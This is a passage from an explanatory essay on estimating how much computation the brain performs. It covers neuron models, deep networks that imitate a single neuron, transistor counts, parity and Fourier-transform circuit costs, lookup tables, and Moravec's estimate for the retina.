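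Both models leave out the neuron's shape. Most inputs arrive on dendrites, branches that can process signals before passing them to the cell body. Dario Amodei, who was then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, suggested to Carlsmith that this wouldn't add much compute. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 inputs. A model without branches needs 1,000 FLOP to add them up and perhaps 10 more for a nonlinear step that determines the output, for a total of 1,010. If ten branches each add up 100 inputs and apply a nonlinear step of their own, the total is only 1,120. Because dendrites join like the branches of a tree, a neuron can't have more of these steps than it has inputs. With these numbers, the branches could multiply the compute by at most about 11.

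But this argument assumes that the simpler model processes all 1,000 inputs at every step. If each input receives one spike a second, only one spike arrives per millisecond on average. A program that does an addition only when a spike arrives would need about 11 FLOP per millisecond for the neuron without branches. With 100 branches, all recalculated every millisecond, it would need about 1,100, or 100 times as many. Carlsmith acknowledges this problem and thinks it may be possible to avoid recalculating every branch at every step.

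For a few neurons and circuits, researchers know enough about the task to judge which details it needs. One neuron helps locusts avoid collisions. Researchers think the complicated electrical behaviour of its branches and cell body amounts to a logarithm, a multiplication and an addition, which a program could do directly. Prinz and colleagues simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-cell model of the crab's stomach circuit and found that very different synapse strengths and cell properties could produce very similar rhythms. A machine could therefore produce the rhythm without copying one animal's exact values. The result doesn't settle how much detail the smooth transitions between rhythms would need.

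### A deep network in place of a neuron

The last row of the table comes from an experiment by Beniaguev, Segev and London at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. They asked how large an artificial network must be to reproduce the input-output function of one neuron from the cortex, the brain's outer layer.

Researchers trained networks to copy a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a common type of cortical neuron. They fed the model random synaptic inputs, recorded its voltage and spikes, and trained the networks to predict both from the same inputs. Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021) reports that a single hidden unit was enough to copy a much simpler model neuron, which adds up its inputs and fires when the total passes a threshold. Copying the pyramidal cell model took seven layers of 128 units each.

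The large network accounted for 94.6 percent of the variation in the cell's voltage. It scored 0.991 at predicting spikes, which means that given one random millisecond with a spike and one without, it would rate the first as more likely to contain a spike 99.1 percent of the time. This is very good, but silent milliseconds greatly outnumber those with spikes. If the cell fired once a second, the network would on average rate about nine silent milliseconds above the one with the spike, though these might be right next to it.

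Carlsmith calculated how much computation the network needs. Each of the 128 units in the first layer combines 1,278 synaptic inputs over 35 time steps, which takes about 5.7 million multiplications. The other six layers add about 3.4 million. With one addition for each multiplication, the total is roughly 20 million FLOP per millisecond, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s (the table rounds this down). Running one such network for every neuron would take 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, about 20,000 times the top of Carlsmith's range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s for the whole brain.

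Much of the difficulty came from NMDA receptors. They respond to a chemical signal at the synapse, but their effect also depends on the local voltage and lasts a relatively long time. When Beniaguev and his colleagues removed this effect from the simulated cell, a network with one hidden layer of 128 units could predict the cell's behaviour. So the full model's response depends in a complicated way on where and when its inputs arrive, which a simple threshold unit does not capture.

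Nautilus also reports that the network ran about 2,000 times faster than the equations it copied. It had no ion channels or dendrites, yet its output nearly matched the simulated cell's. The experiment is therefore evidence that neurons are more complicated than simple units, and that reproducing their behaviour doesn't require copying their physical parts.

Even if many neurons really are like deep networks, that doesn't show that the brain has much more computing power than people had thought, although Nautilus suggests it does. Carlsmith points out that predicting a hurricane may take a supercomputer, but a hurricane can't do everything a supercomputer can. Beniaguev and his colleagues proposed a better test, which is to teach a real pyramidal cell a task that their network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be strong evidence that single neurons do a lot of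 useful computation. Paul Christiano, another technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, was very sceptical that a neuron could do such a task.

The network may also be larger than necessary. Beniaguev and his colleagues expected that a smaller one might do the job, and they released their data so that others could look for one. In an earlier experiment on a different detailed model of a pyramidal neuron, Poirazi and colleagues (2003) had accounted for 94 percent of the variation with a two-layer network. The two experiments used different cells, inputs and measures of success, so they don't contradict each other, but they show that the size of network needed to copy a cortical neuron depends heavily on the set-up.

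It is unclear how closely the random inputs resembled those a pyramidal cell receives in a living brain. Researchers can't yet record from all of a neuron's synapses at once, so they can't compare the simulated cell with a real one under realistic conditions.

A perfect model of a real neuron might be more exact than the neuron's task requires. In the imaginary eye-movement region, for example, a network that predicted every spike to the millisecond would use most of its compute on details that don't affect the eye muscles. Beniaguev and his colleagues measured how hard it is to predict one simulated cell very precisely. To find out how much of that precision a task needs, someone would have to put simpler cells into a working circuit and see whether the circuit still did its job.

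### Counting transistors

A count of parts can be a misleading guide to how much computation a system does. Computers are a good test because engineers know both figures. The V100, the graphics chip that Carlsmith uses for comparison, can perform about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. It has roughly 2 × 10¹⁰ transistors, and its clock ticks more than 10⁹ times a second. Counting one operation per transistor per tick gives 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which is about 200,000 times too high. This is because each floating point operation takes many transistors, and other transistors store data, move it or do nothing during a given tick.

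The mechanistic method could make the same mistake if it counts each synapse as performing one operation when many synapses perform one operation together. But a synapse may be more like an adding circuit than a transistor. In the simplest models, a spike at a synapse raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage, which is one addition. The comparison with the V100 shows that the error could be enormous, but it doesn't show whether the brain estimate contains it.

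Counting one operation per transistor can also give too low a figure if the aim is to simulate the transistors themselves. The MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64, ran at about a million cycles a second. The Visual6502 team reconstructed a nearly identical chip by removing its casing, photographing the silicon through a microscope and tracing the connections among its 3,510 transistors. Suppose a computer running at a billion cycles a second can simulate only a thousand cycles of these transistors a second. It then uses a million of its own cycles for each cycle of the old chip, or about 285 per transistor.

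People can play old games on a modern computer without simulating the original chip's electronics. An ordinary emulator tracks the contents of the chip's memory and registers (the small stores that hold the numbers it is working on). When the 6502 would add two numbers, the modern computer adds them with its own circuits. Sandberg and Bostrom note that copying the electronics as well would be inefficient and contribute little to the functions that interest us. But they allow for exceptions. For example, an emulator might need a detailed model of the electronics to reproduce an analogue video effect that depends on them.

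### A chip with nothing hidden

The emulator needs less computation because its programmer knows what the registers and instructions are. A neuroscientist studying a brain region doesn't have this knowledge and would have to work out the procedure from the region's parts and their activity. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried to do this for the reconstructed chip, using standard neuroscience methods while the simulated chip started up the video games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*.

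They had far better data than anyone has for a brain, with the voltage on every wire and the state of every transistor at every moment. They also knew how the chip works. It reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, carries it out on the numbers in its registers and moves on to the next. A successful analysis should have found something like this cycle.

They first looked at the wiring. *Automatic discovery of cell types and microcircuitry from neural connectomics* had described a program that sorted transistors in one part of the chip into types by their positions and connections. Some of the groups made sense, such as one whose transistors stored the chip's state. But physically the chip has only one type of transistor, and the groups didn't show how it processes an instruction.

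Jonas and Kording then disabled the transistors one at a time, much as a neuroscientist might study brain damage. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect on whether the games started, and removing any of another 1,560 stopped all three. The rest mattered for some games but not others. Some of these did simple jobs, such as helping to add two digits, that *Donkey Kong* happened to need while starting up, so it would be a mistake to call them *Donkey Kong* transistors.

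Recordings of the chip's activity were misleading in similar ways. Some transistors switched on more often when the latest dot on the screen had a particular brightness, though they had no direct role in setting it. Average activity in different parts of the chip had rhythms that looked like those in brain recordings, but they were by-products of the computation. Another method tested whether activity in one part helped to predict later activity in another. It correctly found that the registers influence the accumulator, which holds results, but for one game it missed the influence in the other direction. When Jonas and Kording reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying patterns, some patterns closely followed the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, which are real parts of how the chip works but explain little about what it computes.

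This is a good warning about the methods, though it doesn't prove that they fail on brains. A chip has a very different structure from a brain, and starting a game uses only some of what the chip can do. Jonas and Kording think the damage experiments could have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single arithmetic operation. But the games are no less suitable than many tasks in neuroscience, which also involve several kinds of processing at once.

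Jonas and Kording could run the chip without understanding it, because the wiring and the behaviour of a transistor were enough. Sandberg and Bostrom hope the same will work for brains. They argue that an emulation needs a detailed description of the parts and their interactions but little understanding of the whole. This approach takes extra compute, because a researcher who can copy the parts but can't identify the procedure has to keep every detail that might matter, and can't replace the simulation of thousands of transistors with one addition.

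### Models built from wiring diagrams

The chip could be simulated from its wiring only because engineers know exactly how a transistor responds to its inputs. A connectome, a map of the connections between neurons, doesn't usually show how each neuron and synapse responds to its inputs. Sandberg and Bostrom considered estimating these responses from images of brain tissue to be the hardest and least understood part of building an emulation.

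A map of the connections between neurons can leave out much of what a copy needs. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and researchers have had a map of their connections since 1986. Yet according to Carlsmith, by 2020 nobody had built a simulated worm that behaved like the real one across a wide range of situations. Computing power didn't seem to be the main obstacle. Researchers couldn't tell how much detail about each neuron a simulation needed, because they had no accurate model to simplify.

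One way to fill in the missing values is to train the model to do what the circuit does. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen and colleagues built a network with the measured connections among 64 types of cell in the part of the fruit fly's visual system that detects motion. They didn't know the properties of the individual neurons and synapses, so they treated these as adjustable numbers and trained the network to detect motion in videos. The trained network's activity agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies of the fly, though the training used no recordings of neural activity.

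The model's neurons were far simpler than the pyramidal cell that Beniaguev and his colleagues copied, but they reproduced many known responses of real cells, which gives some support to the idea that a copy can leave out most of the biology. The method also avoids one of the problems with comparing an ordinary image classifier to a brain, because each type of cell in the model has a known counterpart in the fly. But the agreement covers only motion detection, and a different job might depend on details that the model omits.

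The wiring alone wasn't enough for this, because the researchers also had to know the task. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Beiran and Litwin-Kumar examined how much a connectome can reveal when the task is unknown. They gave two artificial networks the same connections but units with different properties, then trained one network to reproduce the other's activity. Sharing the connections often did little to make the networks behave alike. Recordings from a small share of the units could remove most of the uncertainty, even about the unrecorded units. A modeller copying a region whose job is unknown would therefore probably need recordings as well as a wiring diagram.

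## Why the same function can cost far less or far more to compute

As with the cash register, the compute needed to perform an input-output function depends on the procedure, and two procedures for the same function can differ by a factor of three or of many thousands. The function itself determines only a minimum, the least compute with which any method could perform it. Even a modeller with a complete wiring diagram and perfect recordings would therefore learn how much compute is needed for only one procedure.

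Carlsmith makes a similar point with an analogy to bridges. Someone who needs a bridge across a river, and knows of only one like it, can count that bridge's bricks. If it has 100,000, then 100,000 are enough, but a cleverer design might use far fewer. Similarly, the amount of computation the brain's own procedure uses is enough to perform the same function, but another procedure might need far less.

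### The Fourier transform

The Fourier transform, which an engineer can compute with a laser or a chip, also has two very different procedures on the same chip. Suppose a microphone takes 1,024 samples of a sound, x₀ to x₁₀₂₃. The discrete Fourier transform turns them into 1,024 new numbers, each describing one frequency:

Xₖ = x₀ + x₁wᵏ + x₂w²ᵏ + … + x₁₀₂₃w¹⁰²³ᵏ

Here w is a complex number whose powers go around a circle in 1,024 equal steps. The direct procedure computes each sum separately, which takes 1,024 multiplications for each of 1,024 frequencies, or about 1,050,000 in all.

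The fast procedure separates the even-numbered samples from the odd-numbered ones and transforms each half. If Eₖ and Oₖ are the results for the two halves, then

Xₖ = Eₖ + wᵏOₖ and Xₖ₊₅₁₂ = Eₖ − wᵏOₖ

The product wᵏOₖ appears in both formulas, so the program can compute it once and use it for two frequencies. Combining the halves therefore takes only 512 multiplications. Transforming each half directly would bring the total to 524,800, about half as many as before. The program can instead split the halves in the same way, and keep splitting until each piece is a single sample. That takes ten rounds of 512 multiplications, or 5,120 in total.

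Each of these complex multiplications takes 6 FLOP, and each complex addition takes 2. In total, the direct procedure needs about 8.4 million FLOP and the fast one 51,200. Their outputs are the same apart from tiny rounding errors, so nobody could otherwise tell from the output which one the chip had used.

James Cooley and John Tukey published the fast procedure in 1965. An engineer who knew only the direct procedure would have been right that 8.4 million FLOP was enough, but might easily have mistaken it for the minimum. Later versions of the fast procedure need fewer than 35,000 FLOP, and nobody has proved that this is the minimum.

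### Parity

The minimum amount of computation a function needs also depends on which basic operations the machine has and how many it can do in sequence. Parity is a good example because mathematicians know a lot about how much computation it needs. The parity of 20 bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1, and 0 otherwise.

An exclusive-or gate gives the parity of two bits. A chip can compute the parity of 20 bits with 19 of these gates by pairing up the inputs, then pairing up the results, until one signal is left. No circuit of two-input gates can use fewer, because the 20 inputs start as separate pieces, each gate can join at most two pieces into one, and every input has to connect to the output. *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) proves more generally that any function that depends on all N of its inputs needs at least N − 1 two-input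 gates.

If the chip has only AND, OR and NOT gates, and the NOTs aren't counted, each exclusive-or takes three gates, so the total is 57. Claus-Peter Schnorr proved that 57 is the minimum, as *Convergent Gate Elimination and Constructive Circuit Lower Bounds* (Carmosino, Dang and Jackman, 2026) explains. The same function therefore needs at least 19 gates or at least 57, depending on which kinds of gate are available.

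Limiting the number of layers has a much larger effect. Suppose the circuit can have only a layer of ANDs followed by a single OR, though each gate can take any number of inputs. Each AND then has to check all 20 bits. If it left one out, it would output 1 for two patterns that differ only in that bit, and one of them would have the wrong parity. So the circuit needs a separate AND for each of the 524,288 patterns with an odd number of 1s.

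One more layer removes the need for nearly all of these gates. A designer can split the bits into five groups of four. Eight ORs are enough to check that a group is odd, because each rules out one of the eight even patterns, and another eight can check that it is even, which makes 80 ORs for the five groups. The total is odd if one, three or all five groups are odd. This can happen in 16 ways, so the next layer has 16 ANDs, one for each way. With a final OR, the circuit has 97 gates.

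With neuron-like units, even a two-layer circuit needs only 21 units to compute whether an odd number of 20 inputs are on. Each of the 20 units in the first layer adds up the inputs and fires if the sum reaches its threshold, with the thresholds running from 1 to 20. If seven inputs are on, the first seven units fire. The output unit adds the odd-numbered units and subtracts the even-numbered ones, which gives 1 when the number of inputs that are on is odd and 0 when it is even.

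| Circuit for the parity of 20 bits | Layers | Gates or units |
|---|---|---|
| Two-input exclusive-or gates | 5 | 19 |
| Two-input ANDs and ORs | 10 | 57 |
| ANDs and ORs with any number of inputs | 3 | 97 |
| ANDs and ORs with any number of inputs | 2 | 524,289 |
| Threshold units | 2 | 21 |

The parts aren't equivalent across rows, since a unit that adds 20 inputs does more work than a two-input gate. But even if built only from two-input gates, the three-layer AND-and-OR circuit would need 879 gates and the two-layer one about 10 million.

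The gap widens quickly with more inputs. Li and Zhong (2026), in *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness*, give the general rule for computing the parity of n inputs in circuits with d layers of ANDs and ORs. The number of gates grows roughly as 2^(c·n^(1/(d−1))), where c is a constant. The exponent grows in proportion to n for two layers and to the square root of n for three.

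### Lookup tables

A lookup table is the extreme case, because it stores the answer to every possible input and computes nothing when it runs. For a function of 100 binary inputs, the machine uses the inputs as the address of the answer. If fetching counts as one step, every such function takes one step, however complicated it is, but the table needs 2¹⁰⁰ entries (about 1.3 × 10³⁰). Storing them at one bit per atom would take about 60 tonnes of silicon.

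Filling in the table at a billion entries a second would also take about 40 trillion years, nearly 3,000 times the age of the universe. The table moves the work from when it is used to when it is built, and requires memory to store the results.

Trained networks do this to a much smaller extent. Carlsmith cites an image classifier, ResNet-152, that uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. The 10¹⁰ figure is right for running the classifier, but it leaves out the much larger amount of computation used to train it.

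Small lookup tables are useful in practice. A cash register could add any two three-digit numbers in one step with a table of a million entries. With a table of 100 entries, covering every pair of digits, it would need three lookups and some carrying. Most machines can likewise use more memory to do less computation, so a FLOP count means little without a limit on memory. Carlsmith assumes that a machine has as much memory as its FLOP require, but not an unrealistic abundance, and he gives a giant lookup table as an example of what this excludes. Without that condition, a machine could compute any function with a finite number of inputs using zero FLOP.

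The philosopher Ned Block used a table of this kind in 1981 to attack the idea that intelligence depends only on behaviour. He imagined programmers writing down and storing every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When a judge types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three lines, and so on. The machine would converse as well as a person, but Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster. He concluded that whether something is intelligent depends partly on how it produces its behaviour.

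One objection is that nobody could build the machine. If the judge makes ten remarks, each chosen from only a thousand possibilities, the machine has to store 10³⁰ conversations. Block replied that the machine only has to be possible in principle, because his argument is about what the word "intelligent" means. That reply is reasonable for his purpose, but someone estimating compute needs a machine that could exist.

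Block's example is still useful for judging a functional match. In Marr's terms, his machine would compute the same function as a person, as far as an hour of typing can show, with an algorithm that has nothing in common with the person's. The machine performs few operations whether or not it counts as intelligent, but that is not evidence about how many the person's brain performs.

### How many gates most functions need

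In 1949 Claude Shannon proved that most functions have no efficient procedure, however clever the programmer. As Carmosino and colleagues state his result, most functions of n binary inputs need about 2ⁿ/n gates, which is nearly as many as storing the whole table of outputs would take.

He proved this by counting. A function of 20 bits has 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible inputs and can output 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions. Describing a two-input gate takes 4 bits to specify which of 16 operations it performs and 15 bits to specify the source of each input, if the circuit has 30,000 gates. At 34 bits per gate, the whole circuit takes 1,020,000 bits to describe. There are therefore at most 2^1,020,000 circuits of this size, which is less than one for every 2^28,000 functions. Nearly every function of 20 bits needs more than 30,000 gates, while parity needs 19.

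The result has little bearing on brains, because a brain couldn't compute a typical function. A typical function of 100 binary inputs needs about 10²⁸ gates, and the whole human brain has at most about 10¹⁵ synapses. The human retina sends its signals along about a million fibres, and for a typical function of a million binary inputs, the number of gates has more than 300,000 digits. The visual cortex must therefore compute one of the very rare functions that need far fewer gates.

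Those rare functions take little compute because they have structure. The answers in a typical function's table are as irregular as a long series of coin tosses, so there is no shorter way to describe them than to list them. But a visual system can apply the same operation at every point of an image, as Marr's formula for the retina does, and it can rely on regularities in the world, such as the smoothness of most surfaces. The counting argument doesn't show how much compute any of these functions needs, so a region's function might need a thousand times less than the region uses, or nearly as much.

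### Why lower bounds are rare

To show that a machine uses close to the minimum resources, someone would have to prove that every procedure that uses fewer fails, including those nobody has thought of. Mathematicians can do this for parity but for very few other functions.

The main technique is gate elimination. The mathematician sets one input to a fixed value and counts how many gates become redundant. For parity computed with ANDs and ORs, at least three gates always disappear, and the remaining circuit computes the parity of the other bits, or its opposite. Repeating this until one of the 20 bits is left removes at least 57 gates, so any correct circuit needs at least that many.

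The technique has gained very little beyond this for other functions. In *3.1n − o(n) Circuit Lower Bounds for Explicit Functions* (2021), Li and Yang proved that a particular function of n bits needs at least about 3.1 gates per bit when every kind of two-input gate is available. The previous record was only about 0.09 lower, and the record before that, 3 gates per bit, had stood for over 30 years. According to *Short Point Lists*, a preprint by Mishra and Santhanam has since raised the figure to 3.5, while Yianni and Allahyar give the figure as 4. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) points out that no function whose answers a computer can check quickly is yet known to need even 10 gates per bit.

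The same gap exists for problems that almost everyone believes are very hard. The problem called 3-SAT takes a list of conditions, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and asks whether any choice of true and false meets all of them. The best known methods take exponentially longer as the list grows. Yet for one way of writing the list in binary, Yianni and Allahyar's new lower bound is only about 2.4 gates per bit for very long lists, up from the elementary bound of 1.

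Limiting the number of layers makes proofs easier, as it did for parity. For about four decades, the number of gates parity needs was essentially the strongest lower bound anyone had proved for circuits of ANDs and ORs with a fixed number of layers. In 2026 OpenAI published a function that needs more gates than parity does in certain three-layer circuits. Others soon improved on this, and Li and Zhong have now raised the exponent for three layers from about √n to √(n log n). But these results don't apply to the brain, because even very simple model neurons can add up their inputs, and 21 of them were enough to compute parity in two layers.

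Nobody can yet calculate how far a brain region's procedure is from the minimum needed to compute the same function. We can only estimate it indirectly, using evidence about the brain's parts, its history and the machines that might replace it.

### Why a machine might need far less

One reason is that single neurons are noisy, so the brain often uses many of them to hold one quantity, like the 1,000 fibres in the imaginary eye-movement region. A program stores the eye's position as one number, and it needed 1,500 times less compute when it only had to keep the view still.

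The brain's method also needs many more neurons as the required precision rises. If the neurons vary independently, halving the error takes four times as many. Reducing the error from a quarter of a degree to a sixty-fourth would require 256,000 fibres in the brain region, but only four more binary digits in the program.

But real neurons often vary together, which weakens the case for dismissing all those extra cells as protection against noise. If σ² is the variance of one neuron and ρ is the correlation between any two, the variance of the average of n neurons is

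σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

With a correlation of 0.1, averaging 1,000 neurons reduces the error by a factor of only about 3, which ten independent neurons could also do. Either most of the 1,000 are wasted or they also carry other signals. The recordings from mice suggest that they often do, such as signals about movement in visual areas. A machine that replaces all the neurons with one number saves compute only if nothing downstream uses those other signals.

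A machine rarely has to reproduce neural noise, and doing so would take little energy. Neurons release transmitter in small packets, each with a certain probability. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, Christiano estimates that a chip could simulate the random release of ten packets, at modest precision, with about as much energy as one FLOP takes.

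Neurons are also slow. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Jerome Feldman pointed out that a neuron takes several milliseconds to respond to its inputs, while a person can recognise a picture or a word in about half a second. The brain therefore has time for only about 100 steps in a row, though it can do an enormous number of things at each step. A chip whose clock ticks a billion times a second can use procedures with many more steps and fewer operations at each one, which sometimes need less work in total.

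Sorting shows how much the choice of procedure can matter. Merge sort, a standard procedure, can put 1,024 numbers in order with at most 9,217 comparisons. Done one at a time, at 5 milliseconds each, these would take 46 seconds. Another procedure, the bitonic sorting network, makes 512 comparisons at once and finishes in 55 steps, or about a quarter of a second, but it makes 28,160 comparisons in total. A brain that had to sort these numbers quickly would need the bitonic network, and a machine that copied it would make about three times as many comparisons as necessary.

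Keeping a computation shallow does not always require many more operations, though, and 100 steps is a lot more than two or three. The smallest parity circuit for 20 bits has five layers, and the fast Fourier transform of 1,024 samples needs ten rounds, so a brain could run either of these efficient procedures within its 100 steps. Feldman's limit matters for functions whose efficient procedures are long chains, in which each step needs the result of the one before. It also applies only to quick tasks, since somebody who spends an hour writing a program has time for about 700,000 steps of 5 milliseconds.

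Another reason is that evolution can't redesign a brain from scratch. Each change has to work in an animal that already exists, so a poor early arrangement can survive if every path to a better one passes through a worse one. The nerve to a giraffe's voice box, for example, runs down the neck into the chest, around an artery and back up, because that route was short in its fishlike ancestors. A programmer can remove a detour like that from code.

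That example is about layout, and it is weak evidence that the brain's procedures are wasteful. Selection has also had hundreds of millions of years to improve those procedures, and brains use a lot of energy. A human brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of the resting body's energy. But selection acts on energy, space, speed and the chance of surviving, not directly on the number of FLOP. If many low-energy, unreliable operations used less energy in total than a few precise ones, an efficient brain would use more operations than a program needs.

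### Why a machine might need far more

The brain can do some operations with almost no resources by using physics directly. Rahul Sarpeshkar, an engineer who builds electronic circuits inspired by biology, compared analogue and digital circuits in 1998. A single wire can add two electric currents, because the current flowing out is the sum of the currents flowing in, while a digital circuit takes about 240 transistors to add two 8-bit numbers. An analogue circuit can multiply two currents with four to eight transistors, while a digital circuit takes about 3,000 to multiply two 8-bit numbers.

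Neurons add in much the same way. Charge from a thousand synapses collects on a neuron's membrane, and the voltage there reflects all of it at once. A program has to do about a thousand additions and repeat them whenever the inputs change. The membrane also leaks charge, so its voltage follows a differential equation that the program has to solve step by step.

Sarpeshkar acknowledged that analogue circuits are more efficient than digital ones only at low precision. An analogue circuit picks up noise at every stage, and making it more precise soon takes far more resources, while a digital circuit only needs a few more digits. The analogue advantage is also much smaller when measured in FLOP than in transistors, since an addition counts as one FLOP however many transistors it takes. In a later estimate, from 2010, Sarpeshkar included the changing electrical properties of synapses, as well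 as learning and decisions to fire. Carlsmith reports the result as a lower bound of 6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, which is near the top of his own range for the mechanistic method.

The brain's energy supply also limits how much it can gain from analogue physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a brain running on 20 watts can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. If the brain erases at least one bit for each useful FLOP, it does at most about 7 × 10²¹ useful FLOP/s. Christiano expects specialists to find it extremely unlikely that the brain erases less than that per FLOP.

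Christiano doesn't think the principle alone proves this, because a device that erases nothing could escape the limit. If proteins could multiply large matrices without erasing any bits, for example, they could do a lot of useful work with very little energy. But such a device would have to control every physical detail that could affect the result, and Christiano thinks that would make the brain far more impressive than any other biological machinery. He would also bet that the equivalent of one FLOP takes at least ten molecules of ATP, which cells use to carry energy. Carlsmith estimates that the brain uses no more than 10²⁰ ATP molecules a second, so Christiano is very confident that 10²⁰ FLOP/s would be enough to match what people can do. This is a judgement about biology and engineering, but it rules out the most extreme versions of the argument.

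A machine might not need to perform as many operations as the brain. Christiano argues that adding computation helps less when a system can't also move information faster. By his estimate, neurons exchange about 10¹¹ bytes a second with others nearby, while a V100 chip can read its own memory about ten times as fast. If the brain can't move information fast enough to make full use of its computation, a machine that computes less but moves more information could perform as well.

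Short time steps, which make detailed neuron models so demanding to compute, also add to the computation a digital machine must do. As the steps get shorter, the computation grows much faster than the information the spikes carry. Christiano calculates that a neuron firing once a second can convey about 10 bits per spike if its timing is accurate to a millisecond and about 20 if it is accurate to a microsecond, so taking a thousand times as many steps only doubles the information.

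This suggests that much of the computation comes from the way people usually write the program. Christiano thinks a program could collect a neuron's inputs over a longer period and then work out all the spike times at once. This is easy if signals flow in one direction. In a circuit with feedback, a neuron's spikes can affect its own later inputs, so the program can't collect inputs for longer than a spike takes to travel round the loop. If the trip takes 2 milliseconds, the program could still handle twenty 0.1-millisecond steps together.

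The machine in a functional estimate is often a trained network, which can be a wasteful way to compute a simple function. Multiplying two numbers is one FLOP. But suppose a network has only ReLU units, which give straight lines with a bend in them, and has to multiply any two numbers x and y between 0 and 1. It can use the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

and approximate each square with 16 short straight lines. That takes 32 units and about 200 FLOP, and the answer can still be wrong by nearly 0.001. One neuron that helps locusts avoid collisions seems to multiply, so a network of this kind could match it well and cost 200 times more than the multiplication it had learned. A better network could reduce the waste, since deeper ones can approximate a square with fewer units. But training rewards accuracy and usually does nothing to make a network of a fixed size cheaper to run.

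Excessive accuracy can also increase the computation required, as it may have done for the network that predicted a simulated pyramidal cell's spikes to the millisecond.

These considerations apply to different machines, so they don't simply cancel out. Noise, slowness and evolutionary history suggest that the minimum computation needed for the function is less than the brain's procedure uses. Time steps, wasteful networks and excessive accuracy suggest that a particular machine uses more than the minimum, and a better program could remove all three. Only the analogue argument suggests that the minimum itself might be high, because it applies even to the best possible digital program.

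### Whether the brain is close to the minimum

Christiano argues that the brain probably isn't wasteful at everything. He thinks it likely that for at least one task the brain can do, on some set of inputs, its method uses a substantial part of the brain's resources and is within a factor of 10 or 100 of the most efficient possible. A machine that could do everything the brain does would then need computing resources not far below the brain's own.

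He compares the brain with a 1960s computer. Many of its programs were inefficient, but some, such as those for sorting, were probably close to the best possible. His other example is the general version of 3-SAT, in which conditions can be any length. A crude method tries all 2ⁿ combinations of true and false for n variables. Better methods are much faster on many inputs, but most computer scientists believe that no method is much faster than the crude one on the hardest inputs. So even a crude procedure can be close to optimal on some inputs, and this might happen for some of the brain's vast range of procedures and inputs.

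The argument is plausible, but it depends on both conditions holding for the same task. A person who solves a logic puzzle by trying every combination may be using nearly the best possible method. But the person tries perhaps one combination a second, which a pocket calculator could do with almost none of its capacity. The brain uses far more compute than that to see the page and hold the pencil. A 1960s computer could use its whole processor for sorting, but much of the brain is specialised, and a region that evolved for vision can't simply switch to logic.

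We also know more about the efficiency of sorting programs than about the efficiency of the brain. Mathematicians have proved how many comparisons sorting needs, and programmers in the 1960s wrote their programs with efficiency in mind. Nobody has a similar proof for recognising a face or planning a journey. Even the belief about logic problems is far from proved, since the new bound for 3-SAT is only about 2.4 gates per bit. A brain that uses spikes and energy efficiently might still use more FLOP than necessary.

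The choice of tasks matters too. If the tasks included predicting exactly what this brain will do next, the brain would be very good at it and a machine might need an enormous amount of computation. Carlsmith excludes tasks specific to the brain's biology, which seems right, since otherwise the claim could be true of any complicated object, such as a hurricane. He mentions Christiano's claim without investigating it.

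If Christiano is right, the result matters more for whole-brain estimates than for single regions. Suppose the brain's procedures take the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and half of that goes to one task, using a method that needs at most 100 times as much computation as the best possible one. No machine could then do that task with less than 5 × 10¹² FLOP/s. The whole-brain estimate of 10¹¹ to 10¹² FLOP/s from the image classifier would therefore be too low by a factor of at least five. The classifier could still accurately show how much computation it takes to label photographs, because the visual cortex might have little to do with the demanding task.

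## The retina and the visual cortex costed at different levels

How we describe a region's job can change an estimate of the brain's compute more than any dispute about the region's share of the brain. The retina is the clearest example, because researchers have estimated the compute needed both to perform its task and to reproduce the signals it sends.

### The retina as a detector of edges and motion

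A classic estimate comes from Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who wrote programs for robot vision. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, compares the retina with the early stages of such a program. Each of the million fibres in the optic nerve reports on one patch of the image, and its signal marks a difference in brightness between neighbouring points or between one moment and the next. The retina therefore makes about a million detections of edges and movement, and repeats them about ten times a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so a machine that did the same task would need

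10⁶ fibres × 100 calculations × 10 per second = 10⁹ calculations per second

A calculation here is one computer instruction, which is close enough to a FLOP for such a rough estimate.

This is a performance match, and the result depends on the task Moravec chose. People can't tell frames apart above about ten a second, but, as Carlsmith notes, Moravec knew they can still see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. If noticing flicker is part of the job, the machine might need five times as much compute. The estimate also leaves out other things the retina does, such as anticipating the position of a moving object and signalling that an expected flash has not arrived.

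Moravec acknowledged that his comparison was coarse. His figure for the whole brain comes to about 1,000 instructions a second for each neuron, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He assumed very efficient programs that imitate the combined work of about a thousand neurons. In *Ripples and Puddles*, Moravec (2000) adds that representing every neuron would take more compute, "maybe a lot". A program that imitated the brain in pieces larger than edge detectors would need less compute, but would be harder to find. In Marr's terms, he estimated the compute needed for a function and left the choice of algorithm to the programmer.

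### The retina as a source of spikes

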